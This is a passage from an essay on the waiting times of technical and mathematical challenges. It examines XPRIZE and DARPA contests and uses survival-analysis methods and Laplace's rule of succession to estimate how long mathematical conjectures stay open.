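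In 1996 Diamandis offered $10 million for a privately financed spacecraft able to carry three people to 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. The second flight requirement ruled out craft that needed rebuilding after every trip. Twenty-six teams entered. Mojave Aerospace Ventures, set up by the aircraft designer Burt Rutan and the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, won with SpaceShipOne, a small rocket plane that was released in mid-air by a carrier aircraft and glided back to a runway. *X PRIZE Foundation Announces Largest Medical Prize in History*, a 2006 release from the J. Craig Venter Institute, dates the win to 4 October 2004.

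Governments had been sending people above 100 kilometres since 1961, so the eight-year wait for the Ansari XPRIZE measures how long private teams took to do something similar with their own money and a reusable craft. With that caveat, Ansari is the simplest XPRIZE to code, as solved in eight years. It is also the only one of the thirty in which a team met the full terms on a date the organiser did not choose.

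Even this case depends on a deadline, because the prize was due to expire at the end of 2004. If SpaceShipOne's programme had slipped by three months, the foundation would have had to extend the prize or let it expire, and a list of prize outcomes might now show a failure even though the technology was almost the same. More generally, the recorded wait for a prize with an expiry date can't be longer than the time the prize was open.

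### Google Lunar: expired, then partly achieved

On 13 September 2007, XPRIZE and Google announced a $30 million prize fund for a private moon mission. A team had to land a craft softly on the Moon, move it at least 500 metres and send back specified images and data. The first to do it would receive $20 million and the second $5 million, with the rest for bonuses and milestones.

Air & Space Magazine's *And the Google Lunar XPRIZE Goes to… No One* notes that the organisers extended the deadline at least three times. In January 2018 they announced that none of the five remaining teams would launch by the final date, 31 March. Daily Dot reported that Diamandis and the chief executive, Marcus Shingles, blamed fundraising, technical and regulatory problems. XPRIZE puts the teams' total spending at more than $420 million, 14 times the prize fund. No team could have covered such costs from the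 prize, so the timing depended heavily on other investors.

A survival curve should include Google Lunar as an open case of 10.5 years, its length at expiry. Dropping it would be the worst choice, since it is the longest of the three threshold prizes and nobody had reached the goal. Treating it as an ordinary open case is still not quite right, because the Kaplan–Meier method assumes that cases leave observation for reasons unrelated to their chance of being solved, and the organisers stopped when no team was ready. Some teams wanted to carry on. In Physics Today's *The demise of the Google Lunar X Prize*, a founding partner of Synergy Moon says that his team was still planning to fly that year and would like to see the $20 million offered without a time limit.

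Progress toward the goal can still be tracked after the prize ended. In early 2024 Odysseus, a lander built by the Houston company Intuitive Machines, became the first privately built craft to land softly on the Moon, about 16 years after the prize was announced. It met only part of the goal, because it tipped over as it landed and had no rover to cover 500 metres. NASA was also its main customer, whereas the competition was meant to encourage private missions. A careful dataset would therefore record the private soft landing as solved after about 16 years, and separately list the full set of terms as open until a private craft also travels 500 metres on the Moon.

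The 2024 landing suggests that the goal set in 2007 was feasible but that the deadline was too early, even after three extensions. The organisers underestimated the time needed by at least six years.

### Archon: overtaken by the industry

The Archon Genomics prize, announced in October 2006, offered $10 million to the first team to sequence 100 whole human genomes cheaply and to a set standard. According to XPRIZE's *Outpaced by innovation*, teams had 30 days and were allowed one error per million DNA bases, and each genome had to be 98 percent complete. The aim was a "medical grade" genome that doctors could rely on.

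In 2013 the foundation cancelled its genomics competition two weeks before the teams were due to start, according to Harvard Medical School's *Organizers Cancel Archon Genomics X Prize*. It was the first XPRIZE to be cancelled. Only two teams had signed up since recruitment opened in 2011. Diamandis explained in HuffPost's *Outpaced by Innovation* that the prize was not producing the technological changes it was meant to. Sequencing companies had strong commercial reasons to cut their costs and did so without help from the prize.

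XPRIZE now states that by 2013 the industry "had already exceeded those benchmarks". If so, the goal was solved within seven years and Archon belongs among the successes, as a left-censored case of at most seven years. But there are two reasons for doubt:

- **The price limit.** XPRIZE and Harvard Medical School both give it as $10,000 per genome. Drug Discovery News' *X Prize Foundation nixes genetics-oriented prize* reports that the organisers had changed the goal to $1,000, with DNA from people aged 100 or older. A genome cost several thousand dollars to sequence in 2013, so the industry had beaten the higher limit and not the lower one.
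- **The accuracy standard.** The final never took place, so the competition produced no evidence that any machine could reach one error per million bases at 98 percent completeness. Faster and cheaper sequencing does not settle that question.

The most reasonable entries for the Archon Genomics XPRIZE seem to be "solved by 2013" for speed and price at the $10,000 limit, and "open in 2013" for medical-grade accuracy. A dataset should not treat the cancellation like the withdrawal of a hopeless prize. The industry had reached or nearly reached the prize's goal, so coding it as open at seven years makes the survival curve fall too slowly.

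### What the coding does to the estimate

With so few cases, each of these decisions changes the answer a great deal. The table gives an estimated half-life for the three threshold prizes, calculated the same way as for the five invented challenges earlier.

| How the cases are coded | Solved | Years observed | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prize that paid out (Ansari) | 1 of 1 | 8 | 5.5 years |
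| All three, by the fate of the prize | 1 of 3 | 25.5 | 18 years |
| Archon also counted as solved in 2013 | 2 of 3 | 25.5 | 9 years |
| Google Lunar also counted as solved by the 2024 landing | 3 of 3 | 31 | 7 years |

The four rows describe the same three prizes, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than three. The third row is probably the fairest if one accepts the $10,000 limit and XPRIZE's account of the sequencing. Three cases are too few to support a base rate in any row, and only one of the thirty competitions has produced a clean waiting time.

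### How XPRIZE chooses its goals

XPRIZE designs its competitions with outside experts and aims for "audacious but achievable" targets, a phrase very close to the Obama White House's definition of a grand challenge. Independent judges alone decide whether anyone has won. Diamandis adds that each prize should address a market failure, something companies would not do on their own, and should create a new industry if possible. By that standard Archon was a poor choice, because the market turned out to be working well.

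The choice also depends on who will pay, because XPRIZE raises both the prize money and the running costs from sponsors. For Wildfire, the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation and Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, put up $10 million, and the defence company Lockheed Martin added a $1 million bonus prize. XPRIZE also names some goals publicly before it has the money. Its website lists critical minerals and ovarian health among the competitions it is still raising funds for, and in October 2026 XPRIZE (2026) announced a gathering of innovators to choose its next competitions. For a prize named before it is funded, the start date could be the day XPRIZE names the goal or the day it opens the funded competition, but only the second gives teams a firm reason to start work.

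When he cancelled Archon, Diamandis wrote that a foundation launching only prizes it knew would succeed was "not taking enough risk". He and Shingles similarly wrote of Google Lunar that if every XPRIZE had a winner, "we are not being audacious enough". Anousheh Ansari, the current chief executive, said much the same after Feed the Next Billion. Each statement explained a competition that had just ended without a winner, so they are weak evidence of how the foundation picks goals in advance. The record supports them somewhat, since five of the eleven competitions with a fixed bar had no winner.

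Diamandis also conceded that a prize can miss its objective because the organisers "did not make it hard enough". XPRIZE has erred in both directions. Google Lunar's goal needed much more time than the foundation allowed, while the sequencing industry reached Archon's price target before the competition could start. XPRIZE chooses goals professionally and with expert advice, but it misjudged the timing by years in both cases.

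## DARPA's driverless-vehicle races and other contests

DARPA ran its desert race for driverless vehicles twice because nobody finished the first one. The second race makes the time to a solution easier to measure than in the XPRIZE competitions that closed when no team was ready. In the rules for the first race, DARPA promised to hold a new one about every year until a team won or Congress's permission to award prizes ran out, which under the original law would have happened at the end of September 2007.

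Sources disagree on when DARPA announced the challenge. Miles's *Grand challenge showcases unmanned vehicle technology* reports that DARPA first declared it in July 2002, while Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* reports that DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, announced it in February 2003. The February announcement can't have been the first, because a DARPA press release from January 2003, *Competitors’ Conference Set for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicle Race*, already describes the race and its $1 million prize. July 2002 therefore seems the better date. A vehicle met the terms in October 2005, a little over three years after that date.

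By 2002 the US military had already paid for more than a decade of research on driverless ground vehicles and had received, in Scientific American's words, "only a few slow and clumsy prototypes".

### March 2004: nobody finishes

DARPA's first race crossed 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, from Barstow in California to Primm in Nevada. DARPA offered $1 million to the fastest vehicle to finish in under ten hours without human help. Colonel Jose Negron, who led the programme, said shortly beforehand that he was confident at least some vehicles would make it. Fifteen started on 13 March 2004, and the best covered 7.4 miles.

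That vehicle was Sandstorm, a converted Humvee built by the Red Team at Carnegie Mellon University. *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2004) is the team's frank account of the run. The team relied on about 650 gigabytes of map data and aerial images it had gathered in advance. When DARPA revealed the course a few hours before the start, 14 people corrected a computer-drawn route segment by segment. Sandstorm only had to use its sensors to adjust that route around obstacles the maps had missed.

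The driverless vehicle Sandstorm hit three fence posts because its steering software did not plan a path around them, even though its laser had detected them. It spent almost two minutes pushing against the third before the post gave way. It then hit a boulder, because the planned route ran about a metre left of the middle of the road and the software could not steer far enough from that route to avoid it. At a hairpin bend, a sharp angle in the planned route caused the software to discard its laser data. Sandstorm carried on by satellite positioning alone, cut the corner and slid its left wheels off the trail. It then spun its wheels against a buried rock for nearly seven minutes, until the crew following it shut it down.

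Sandstorm's problems did not require new science to fix, and the team already knew about the weakness that caused the fence-post collisions. Urmson and colleagues blame a compressed schedule that left too little time for testing. Sandstorm had also rolled over during preparations, and the replacement laser scanned the ground 15 times a second instead of the intended 50. The vehicle's pace of a little over 15 miles an hour was fast enough to finish in time.

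### October 2005: what changed in 19 months

DARPA announced a second race the day after the first and doubled the prize. Applications rose from 106 to 195, according to DARPA's (2006) report to Congress, and 23 vehicles started on 8 October 2005. Five completed the 132-mile course. Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg adapted by a Stanford University team, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, and the Red Team's two vehicles came second and third. The fifth finisher, a large truck called TerraMax, stopped for the night in the desert and averaged 10.2 miles an hour, so it drove for about 13 hours and was the only finisher to exceed the ten-hour limit.

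Hardware contributed little to the improvement. Before both races, DARPA told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically cover the route, and its report calls the competition "in large measure a software race". *Stanley*, the Stanford team's paper (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006), describes two pieces of software that made a measurable difference.

One improvement to Stanley's software reduced the number of false obstacles. Five lasers on the car's roof measured the height of the ground ahead, and the software treated two nearby points at very different heights as an obstacle. But the lasers pointed as far as 30 metres ahead, so an error of less than half a degree in the car's estimate of its own tilt could make flat ground look like an obstacle. With a simple height test, the software marked 12.6 percent of drivable ground as blocked. The team noticed that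 the error grew with the time between two measurements, and changed the test to allow for this. They then tuned its settings automatically on recordings of a person driving over clear ground. After these changes, the software marked 0.002 percent of drivable ground as blocked.

The second let the car drive faster. The lasers could detect obstacles only up to about 22 metres away, which was enough for 25 miles an hour, but the team thought it needed 35. The software therefore learned the colours of the ground that the lasers had just found clear, and used a colour camera to look for similar ground up to 70 metres ahead. It could adapt within seconds when the surface changed, for instance from tarmac to grass. The camera affected only the car's speed, not its steering. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without it Stanley would have finished in about 7 hours and 5 minutes, possibly behind Sandstorm.

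Testing probably mattered as much as either method. The Stanford team had a working prototype almost a year before the race and recorded how far it drove, on average, before a person had to take over. That distance rose from about one mile in December 2004 to 20 miles by July 2005, and the vehicle drove the last 418 miles before the qualifying event in late September without a failure.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when Stanley became able to finish the race. If failures occur at a constant rate, a car that fails every 20 miles on average has a chance of exp(−132/20), or about one in 700, of covering 132 miles, so Stanley was almost certainly not ready in July. A car that fails more often than about every 140 miles has less than a 5 percent chance of driving 418 miles without a failure, and one that fails every 140 miles has about a 39 percent chance of finishing the race. By late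 September, Stanley's chance of finishing was therefore probably at least 39 percent, assuming the race was about as hard as the team's test routes.

The desert races show only that the problem was solved at some time between March 2004 and October 2005, which statisticians would call an interval-censored result. Stanley's test record narrows this to the last few months of that period, although another team may have been ready earlier. The record also suggests that the outcome depended on when DARPA held the race. The rules had described a race about once a year. If DARPA had held the second one in March 2005, Stanley would probably have broken down within a few miles, and readers might have concluded that the field had stalled.

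The change from 7 miles to 132 also somewhat overstates the progress. In 2004 the difficult switchbacks came early, at about mile 7, while the 2005 course began on a dry lake bed and had its hardest stretch, a narrow mountain pass, at the end. A vehicle with Sandstorm's faults might have gone many more miles on the second course before reaching anything as hard as that hairpin. Still, the 2005 vehicles got through the pass, where, according to Thrun and colleagues, a car that only followed the satellite coordinates would probably have failed.

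### November 2007: the Urban Challenge

On 1 May 2006 DARPA (2006) announced that its next contest, the Urban Challenge, would take place on 3 November 2007. Vehicles had to drive 60 miles through a mock city in under six hours, obeying traffic laws while merging, crossing busy intersections and avoiding other cars. This time DARPA also offered some teams up to $1 million each in development money.

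The event took place on the announced day, at a former air base in Victorville, California. Eleven vehicles reached the final and six finished. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won the $2 million first prize with a run of just over four hours. Stanford's Junior came second and Virginia Tech's Odin third. According to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007), 150 DARPA officials judged the driving with the California driver handbook in hand.

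DARPA chose both dates for the Urban Challenge, so the 18 months between announcement and result are weak evidence of how hard the task was. Six of the 11 finalists finished, which suggests that the best teams had some margin, and one of them might have succeeded a year earlier. But the course was easier than an ordinary city because it had no pedestrians or cyclists, and the human drivers were professionals.

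### From the race to the road

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, Congress set a goal that one-third of operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. Kairos Autonomi's *Deadline Is Here for 2001 Congressional Mandate to DoD* dates the law to 30 October 2000. DARPA told Congress that its driverless-vehicle races supported this goal, and described the 132-mile route as representative of military supply missions.

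The armed forces missed the target by a wide margin. Heidi Shyu, then the Army's head of acquisition, called it "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. She added that unmanned vehicles had been useful for narrower jobs, such as neutralising roadside bombs. About two decades after the law, the Army's chief of staff told senators that the service was "aggressively pursuing" unmanned vehicles linked to ones with human crews, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In December 2026, just over 26 years after the law, the goal is still unmet.

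Civilian use came sooner, partly through the work of the same people. In 2009 Google started a self-driving car project under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and hired Chris Urmson from Carnegie Mellon. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Waymo began selling rides around Phoenix, Arizona, in December 2018, mostly with an employee in the driver's seat. It opened a driverless service to the general public there on 8 October 2020, exactly 15 years after Stanley's win. In 2022 Baidu began charging for fully driverless rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing, China.

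By early 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its cars still work only inside zones it has mapped and approved, and remote staff advise them when they get stuck. Some rivals have dropped out, including General Motors, which stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024, a little over a year after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. DARPA's retrospective web page, *Grand Challenge*, credits the races with making fleets of autonomous cars "a near certainty for the first quarter of the 21st century", which was about right for taxis in a few cities but wrong for the Army.

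| Goal | Start | Reached | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the desert course | July 2002 | October 2005 | 3 years |
| Finish the urban course | May 2006 | November 2007 | 1.5 years, on a date set in advance |
| Public taxi service with no driver | July 2002 | October 2020 | 18 years |
| One-third of US ground combat vehicles unmanned | 30 October 2000 | not reached by December 2026 | just over 26 years so far |

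The third row counts from the first race so that the prize and the driverless taxi service can be compared, although nobody announced a driverless taxi as a challenge in 2002, when DARPA wanted supply convoys. The service still took another 13 years after the Urban Challenge, which resembled taxi work much more closely.

Much of that gap comes from reliability. To win, Stanley had to drive well for one day, on a closed course, followed by a crew who could stop it by radio. American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every half a million miles, more than a thousand times the 418 miles Stanley drove without a failure. The two measures differ, since most of Stanley's failures in testing would not have caused a crash. Between December 2004 and July 2005, the distance between its failures grew twentyfold. If that pace had continued, the distance would have passed half a million miles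 in the middle of 2007.

The rapid early progress did not continue, for reasons that probably apply to other technologies. Early in development, a few common faults cause most failures, so fixing one brings a large gain. The remaining failures are rare and varied, so even finding them takes a great deal of driving. The task also grew beyond what early vehicles could do. Thrun and colleagues wrote in 2006 that Stanley could not drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks. DARPA acknowledged the same year that a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments "remains a challenge".

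### DARPA's other contests

DARPA went on to use the format for very different problems. The table lists nine later contests in order of announcement and omits some smaller ones, such as a 2014 contest for radio systems that must share a crowded channel.

| Contest | Task | Announced | Ended | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Challenge ("Red Balloon") | find ten weather balloons placed across the United States | October 2009 | December 2009 | 0.1 | winner: a team from MIT |
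| UAVForge | build a small drone that can watch a distant target | May 2011 | May 2012 | 1 | no winner |
| Shredder Challenge | piece together five sets of shredded documents | October 2011 | December 2011 | 0.1 | winner: a small team from San Francisco |
| Robotics Challenge | robots that can work in a disaster zone | April 2012 | June 2015 | 3.2 | winner: Team KAIST, South Korea |
| Cyber Grand Challenge | programs that find and repair software flaws unaided | October 2013 | August 2016 | 2.8 | winner: ForAllSecure |
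| Subterranean Challenge | robots that search tunnels and caves | December 2017 | September 2021 | 3.8 | winner: CERBERUS, an international university team |
| Launch Challenge | two satellite launches at short notice from different sites | April 2018 | March 2020 | 1.9 | no winner |
| Triage Challenge | sensors and robots that help medics sort casualties | late 2022 | final round planned for late 2026 | about 4 | two of three rounds held by the end of 2025 |
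| AI Cyber Challenge | AI systems that find and fix flaws in open-source software | August 2023 | August 2025 | 2 | winner: Team Atlanta |

Seven of the nine contests led up to a final on a date that DARPA had chosen, as the Urban Challenge did. The other two, the balloon and shredder contests, ended as soon as someone completed the task. DARPA also set the difficulty of the seven contests with finals. DARPA (2014) reported that robots did so well in the Robotics Challenge trials of December 2013 that it decided to make the final harder. Because the organiser can make the task harder partway through, the time from announcement to final does not measure how long any particular goal took.

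Having a winner also does not mean that anyone fully solved the problem, since most of these contests were won by the best entry. Three robots completed all eight tasks in the Robotics final, so that challenge can fairly be called solved, although other robots fell over. In the Subterranean final, the two best teams each found 23 of 40 hidden objects, and a tie-break on time decided the winner. Mayhem, the program that won the Cyber Grand Challenge, then entered a hacking contest against human teams the same week and came last. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the finalists together found 86 percent of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 68 percent, up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. That is a large gain, but there is no threshold for calling the problem solved.

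The two contests with a natural finish are not much more useful. DARPA put up its ten balloons on the morning of 5 December 2009, and the MIT team located them all in under nine hours. The five weeks since the announcement were only preparation time. The team won by recruiting people with rewards of $2,000 for finding a balloon, $1,000 for recruiting the finder, and so on up the chain. The Shredder Challenge took 33 days, ending two days before its closing date in early December, and the winners combined software with a lot of human matching. Neither contest needed much new technology, so their short waits can't be compared with the desert race.

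Contests without a winner are easy to miscode. DARPA ended UAVForge after a fly-off in which none of the nine teams completed the basic mission. In the Launch Challenge, two of the three finalists, Vector and Virgin Orbit, dropped out, and the third, Astra, halted its countdown with less than a minute to go on the last permitted day. Astra first reached orbit in November 2021. In September 2023 another company, Firefly, launched an American military satellite 27 hours after receiving the order. That was more than five years after DARPA announced the challenge, and the launch met only part of the terms, which called for two launches from two sites. The challenge's full goal, like Google Lunar's, belongs in a dataset as an open case, 1.9 years old when the contest ended.

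Ten of these contests, including the desert and urban races, have ended, eight of them with a winner. Their median length is about two years. As with XPRIZE, this mostly reflects how long the contests were scheduled to run, which probably depends more on budgets and staffing than on difficulty, since DARPA's programme managers usually stay only three to five years. Essentially only the desert race, at about three years, shows how long a technical challenge took to solve.

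That result depended partly on DARPA's decision to hold the desert race again. DARPA did not rerun UAVForge or the Launch Challenge after they failed. If it had not rerun the desert race either, the race would be recorded as a third failure, after less than two years, for a goal that four vehicles reached 19 months later.

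## The conjectures listed on Wikipedia

A mathematical conjecture stays open until someone proves or disproves it. Unlike the length of most XPRIZE and DARPA contests, its waiting time doesn't depend on an organiser's calendar, and nobody withdraws it when progress stalls. This makes conjectures the best large set of threshold challenges available. Choosing which ones to count is difficult because mathematicians keep no register of conjectures. The people who have measured the waits have mostly relied on lists compiled by Wikipedia's volunteer editors.

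### Three estimates on one scale

Arbesman and Courtland had only 18 solved problems. Hisano and Sornette built their larger set from Wikipedia's "list of conjectures", which then had about 160 entries. They looked up the year each conjecture was stated and the year it was settled, going back to the original publication where they could. They dropped 16 for lack of reliable dates. Of the remaining 144, 60 had been proved or disproved by January 2012 and 84 were open.

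In 2014, AI Impacts made a list from conjectures that Wikipedia mentioned, and in 2020 it checked whether the status of any had changed. Bergal drew a Kaplan–Meier curve from this list and fitted a constant yearly rate to it. The three results were published in different forms (a probability, a rate and a half-life), but they convert to the same units.

| Estimate | Yearly solution rate | Half-life | Mean wait | Chance of a solution in any ten years | Share still open after 100 years |
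|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman and Courtland, 50% for P versus NP, counted from 1971 | 1.3% | 53 years | 76 years | 12% | 27% |
| Hisano and Sornette | 1.0% | 69 years | 100 years | 10% | 37% |
| Bergal | 0.59% | 117 years | 169 years | 6% | 55% |

The first row involves some guesswork. Arbesman and Courtland did not assume a constant rate, and we took their forecast to mean that half of such problems are solved within 53 years of being announced. This row gives the shortest wait of the three, as we'd expect from a sample with no unsolved problems.

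The gap between the other two rows probably says more about lists and methods than about mathematics. Bergal fitted the 117-year figure with a spreadsheet function that draws a straight line through the logarithms of the curve's points. That gives a step resting on two or three ancient conjectures as much weight as a step resting on dozens of modern ones. The curve also reaches zero at 750 years, because somebody had solved the conjecture with the longest wait on the list, and the fit had to leave this point out because zero has no logarithm. The summary of the same page rounds the half-life to "about 100 years". It seems fair to read 69 and 117 years as one rough answer, that about half of the conjectures famous enough for Wikipedia last somewhere near a century. (Remembered conjectures are unusual, because people tend to forget the ones that somebody settled quickly.)

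### Where the 1 percent comes from

Hisano and Sornette estimated solution times by simulation, rather than by dividing the number of solutions by the years of observation. They first counted how many of the listed conjectures had been posed by each date since 1850, and found that the total grew by about 2 percent a year, tripling every 55 years. World population, which they used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians, grew by about 1.8 percent a year in their fit, which starts in 1750. They then simulated lists in which new conjectures appear at the same growing pace and each takes a random time to be solved. They adjusted the distribution of these times until the simulated lists resembled the real one, including its ratio of solved to open conjectures.

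For a constant rate, a little algebra gives nearly the same answer as the simulation. Suppose the flow of new conjectures grows at a rate a and mathematicians solve each at a yearly rate r. The ages of the conjectures, solved or not, then follow the density a·exp(−aτ), where τ is the time since announcement, and one of age τ is still open with probability exp(−rτ). Multiplying and adding up over all ages gives

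share still open = a / (a + r)

and therefore r = a × (solved ÷ open). The ratio that Hisano and Sornette matched was 42 solved to 80 open. With a = 0.02, this gives r = 0.0105, or about 1 percent a year.

A weakness of this estimate is that the rate is proportional to the assumed growth in new conjectures. If that growth had been 3 percent a year, the same 42 and 80 would give a rate of 1.6 percent and a half-life of 44 years.

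The ratio is 42 to 80 rather than 60 to 84, apparently because Hisano and Sornette removed every conjecture with a wait of less than 20 years. The list had looked incomplete to them. If the number of new conjectures grows by 2 percent a year, about a third of all conjectures should be less than 20 years old. A complete list of 144 would then include nearly 50 posed since 1992, most of them still open, but only four open ones seem to have been that young. Hisano and Sornette argue from the shape of the whole distribution that the list is missing many conjectures with waits of a few years to a few decades, since editors mostly record those that went unsolved for a long time or mattered a great deal.

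They also tried three other distributions, which fit about as well as the constant rate, and kept the constant rate because it was the simplest. The four fitted distributions lead to very different conclusions on some questions and modestly different ones on others.

| Distribution | Median wait | Mean wait | Chance that a conjecture open for 41 years is solved in the next 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (constant rate) | 69 years | 100 years | 11% |
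| Lognormal | 67 years | 137 years | 12% |
| Inverse Gaussian | 60 years | 72 years | 21% |
| Burr type III | 15 years | infinite | 9% |

The Burr distribution makes extremely long waits so likely that its mean is infinite. The study's commonly quoted mean wait of 100 years is therefore one of its least secure results. Forecasts over about a decade for problems of middling age are steadier, but they still differ by a factor of more than two.

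Hisano and Sornette acknowledged this. They wrote only that they could not reject the 1 percent rate, and they titled the journal version of their study *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2013).

### More mathematicians, and more conjectures

They worried most about the growth in the number of mathematicians, which D. Bolton had raised in a letter to *New Scientist* in February 2011 as an objection to forecasting from how long past conjectures took to solve.

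If the number of mathematicians had grown by 2 percent a year throughout, a conjecture that stayed open for the whole of the last century would have received only as much work as 43 years at today's level. Fermat's Last Theorem, which was open for about 357 years, would have received about 50 years' worth. The assumption of steady growth is crude, particularly for the years before 1800. On this assumption, old conjectures look hard mainly because few people were working on them, and a half-life in calendar years overstates how long a new conjecture will last.

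A good reply is that the additional mathematicians also pose more conjectures. If both grow at 2 percent a year, the effort available for each conjecture stays the same, and so might the rate. The simulation by Hisano and Sornette in effect assumes this. It is unclear from their own counts whether the rate was constant. The total number of solutions on the list grew by about 3.5 percent a year from 1850 to 2000, faster than the 2 percent for new conjectures, so the yearly solution rate may have been rising. But a list has to accumulate problems before it can accumulate solutions, and Wikipedia's editors probably know recent proofs better than old ones. Either would produce the same pattern without any change in the rate.

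Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, tested more directly whether the wait for a proof has changed. They collected 61 conjectures proved since 1960, using a Wikipedia list and expert advice, and averaged the waits for the conjectures proved in each year. The 32 yearly averages showed no significant trend. They took this as support for their broader claim that knowledge grows at a steady pace even though the number of scientific publications has grown exponentially.

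This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sample leaves out open conjectures, as Arbesman and Courtland's did. If the number of new conjectures grew by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of open conjectures were solved each year, the conjectures solved in any given year would have waited an average of 1/(0.02 + 0.01), or 33 years. The true mean wait would be 100 years, but the solved cases would be mostly young because most conjectures would be young. If the solution rate then doubled to 2 percent, the average among solved cases would eventually fall only to 25 years. That drop would be very hard to detect in 32 averages, especially because the sample includes waits of 357 years (Fermat) and 387 years (the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres).

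The table of dates that Kang and colleagues published contains 52 conjectures proved by 2011, and half of them took 30 years or less. A reader of this table alone might expect a new conjecture to stay open for about 30 years, which is less than half of even the shorter half-life from the lists that include open conjectures.

The available lists are too small and patchy to show how much the growth in the number of mathematicians has shortened the time it takes to solve a typical conjecture. The effect could be anywhere from nothing to a factor of two or more.

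### P versus NP by 2024

Hisano and Sornette gave P versus NP a 41 percent chance of being solved between 2012 and 2024. At a constant rate of 1 percent a year, the chance would be 11 percent. They allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, which could in principle explain the difference.

Growth in the number of mathematicians doesn't seem to explain the 41 percent chance of a solution between 2012 and 2024. If the annual rate of solution was 1 percent in 2012 and then rose by 2 percent a year along with the number of mathematicians, the chance by 2024 was about 13 percent. If the rate was already 1 percent in 1971 and rose at the same pace, it reached 2.3 percent by 2012, and the chance was about 27 percent. Getting to 41 percent in 12 years takes a rate of 4.4 percent a year, more than four times the fitted one. The simplest explanation is that the 41 percent figure also includes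 the 41 years from 1971 to 2012.

Arbesman and Courtland's 50 percent figure may have the same flaw. As a forecast for the 14 years after 2010, it implies a solution rate of about 5 percent a year, or a half-life of 14 years. Neither of the larger lists comes close to supporting that rate.

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled theorists three times on when they expect an answer to P versus NP, and his *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* compares the results. In the poll published in 2012, about the time of the 41 percent forecast, only 19 of 152 respondents (12.5 percent) named a date before 2030, which is close to the corrected 11 percent. Ten years earlier, 17 of 100 had expected an answer before 2020, but none came.

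The polls agree with the 1 percent rate over the longer run too:

| Poll published | Respondents who expected an answer before 2100 | Chance before 2100 at 1% a year | Chance before 2100 at 0.59% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 62% | 63% | 44% |
| 2012 | 53% | 59% | 41% |
| 2019 | 66% | 56% | 39% |

The share of people who name a date before 2100 is not the same as the probability of a solution by then, and the respondents were volunteers. Some of the agreement is surely luck. Still, the experts presumably thought more about the problem itself than about base rates, and their answer was close to the cruder method's.

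One of them, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, replied, "It's a Poisson distribution so I'll always say 50 years in the future." This implies a constant rate, under which the expected remaining wait stays the same however long people have already waited. Fortnow has since become more pessimistic, or at least more definite. A June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) predicts that neither people nor machines will find a proof in Fortnow's lifetime.

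### Laplace's rule of succession

A constant rate also implies that a conjecture open for 200 years is exactly as likely to be solved next year as one posed last week. Many people would give the older conjecture worse odds, because they take a long record of failure as evidence of difficulty.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession builds in that intuition. If an experiment has succeeded S times in T trials, the rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at

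(S + 1) / (T + 2)

The rule comes from assuming that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then updating on the trials. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the estimate is above zero even for something that has never happened. If each year counts as a trial, a conjecture still open after T years has a 1/(T + 2) chance of being resolved in the next year. That chance is one in three after one year and one in 102 after a century.

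Counting a year as one trial is arbitrary, however, and it affects the answer. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate this with an imaginary region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One seismologist treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. A colleague treats it as ten yearly trials, multiplies the ten yearly chances together and gets 11/21, or 52 percent. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 1/2. The two seismologists disagree because their choices of trial length imply different starting assumptions. Before seeing any data, the first gives a quiet decade a chance of 1/2 and the second a chance of 1/11.

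Sevilla and Erdil therefore replace trials with a continuous rate λ, the average number of events per unit of time. They look for a starting assumption about λ that stays the same whether one measures time in days or in decades, and the only one that does so gives each value a weight proportional to 1/λ. These weights add up to infinity, which is no obstacle once there has been at least one event. With no events the calculation breaks down, and they repair it by adding one imaginary success. Cutting time into ever finer trials under Laplace's original rule leads to the same place. The chance of no event in the next t years, after S events in T years, is then

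(1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

For a conjecture that has been open for T years, S is zero, so the chance that it stays open for another t years is T/(T + t). A problem that has been open for 40 years has a 50% chance of staying open for at least 40 more.

The choice of unit greatly affects the estimated chance that a young conjecture will be solved within the next year, but hardly affects it for an old one.

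| Age of the conjecture | Laplace, yearly trials | Laplace, monthly trials | Time-invariant rule | Constant rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% | 48% | 50% | 1% |
| 20 years | 4.5% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 1% |
| 100 years | 0.98% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 1% |

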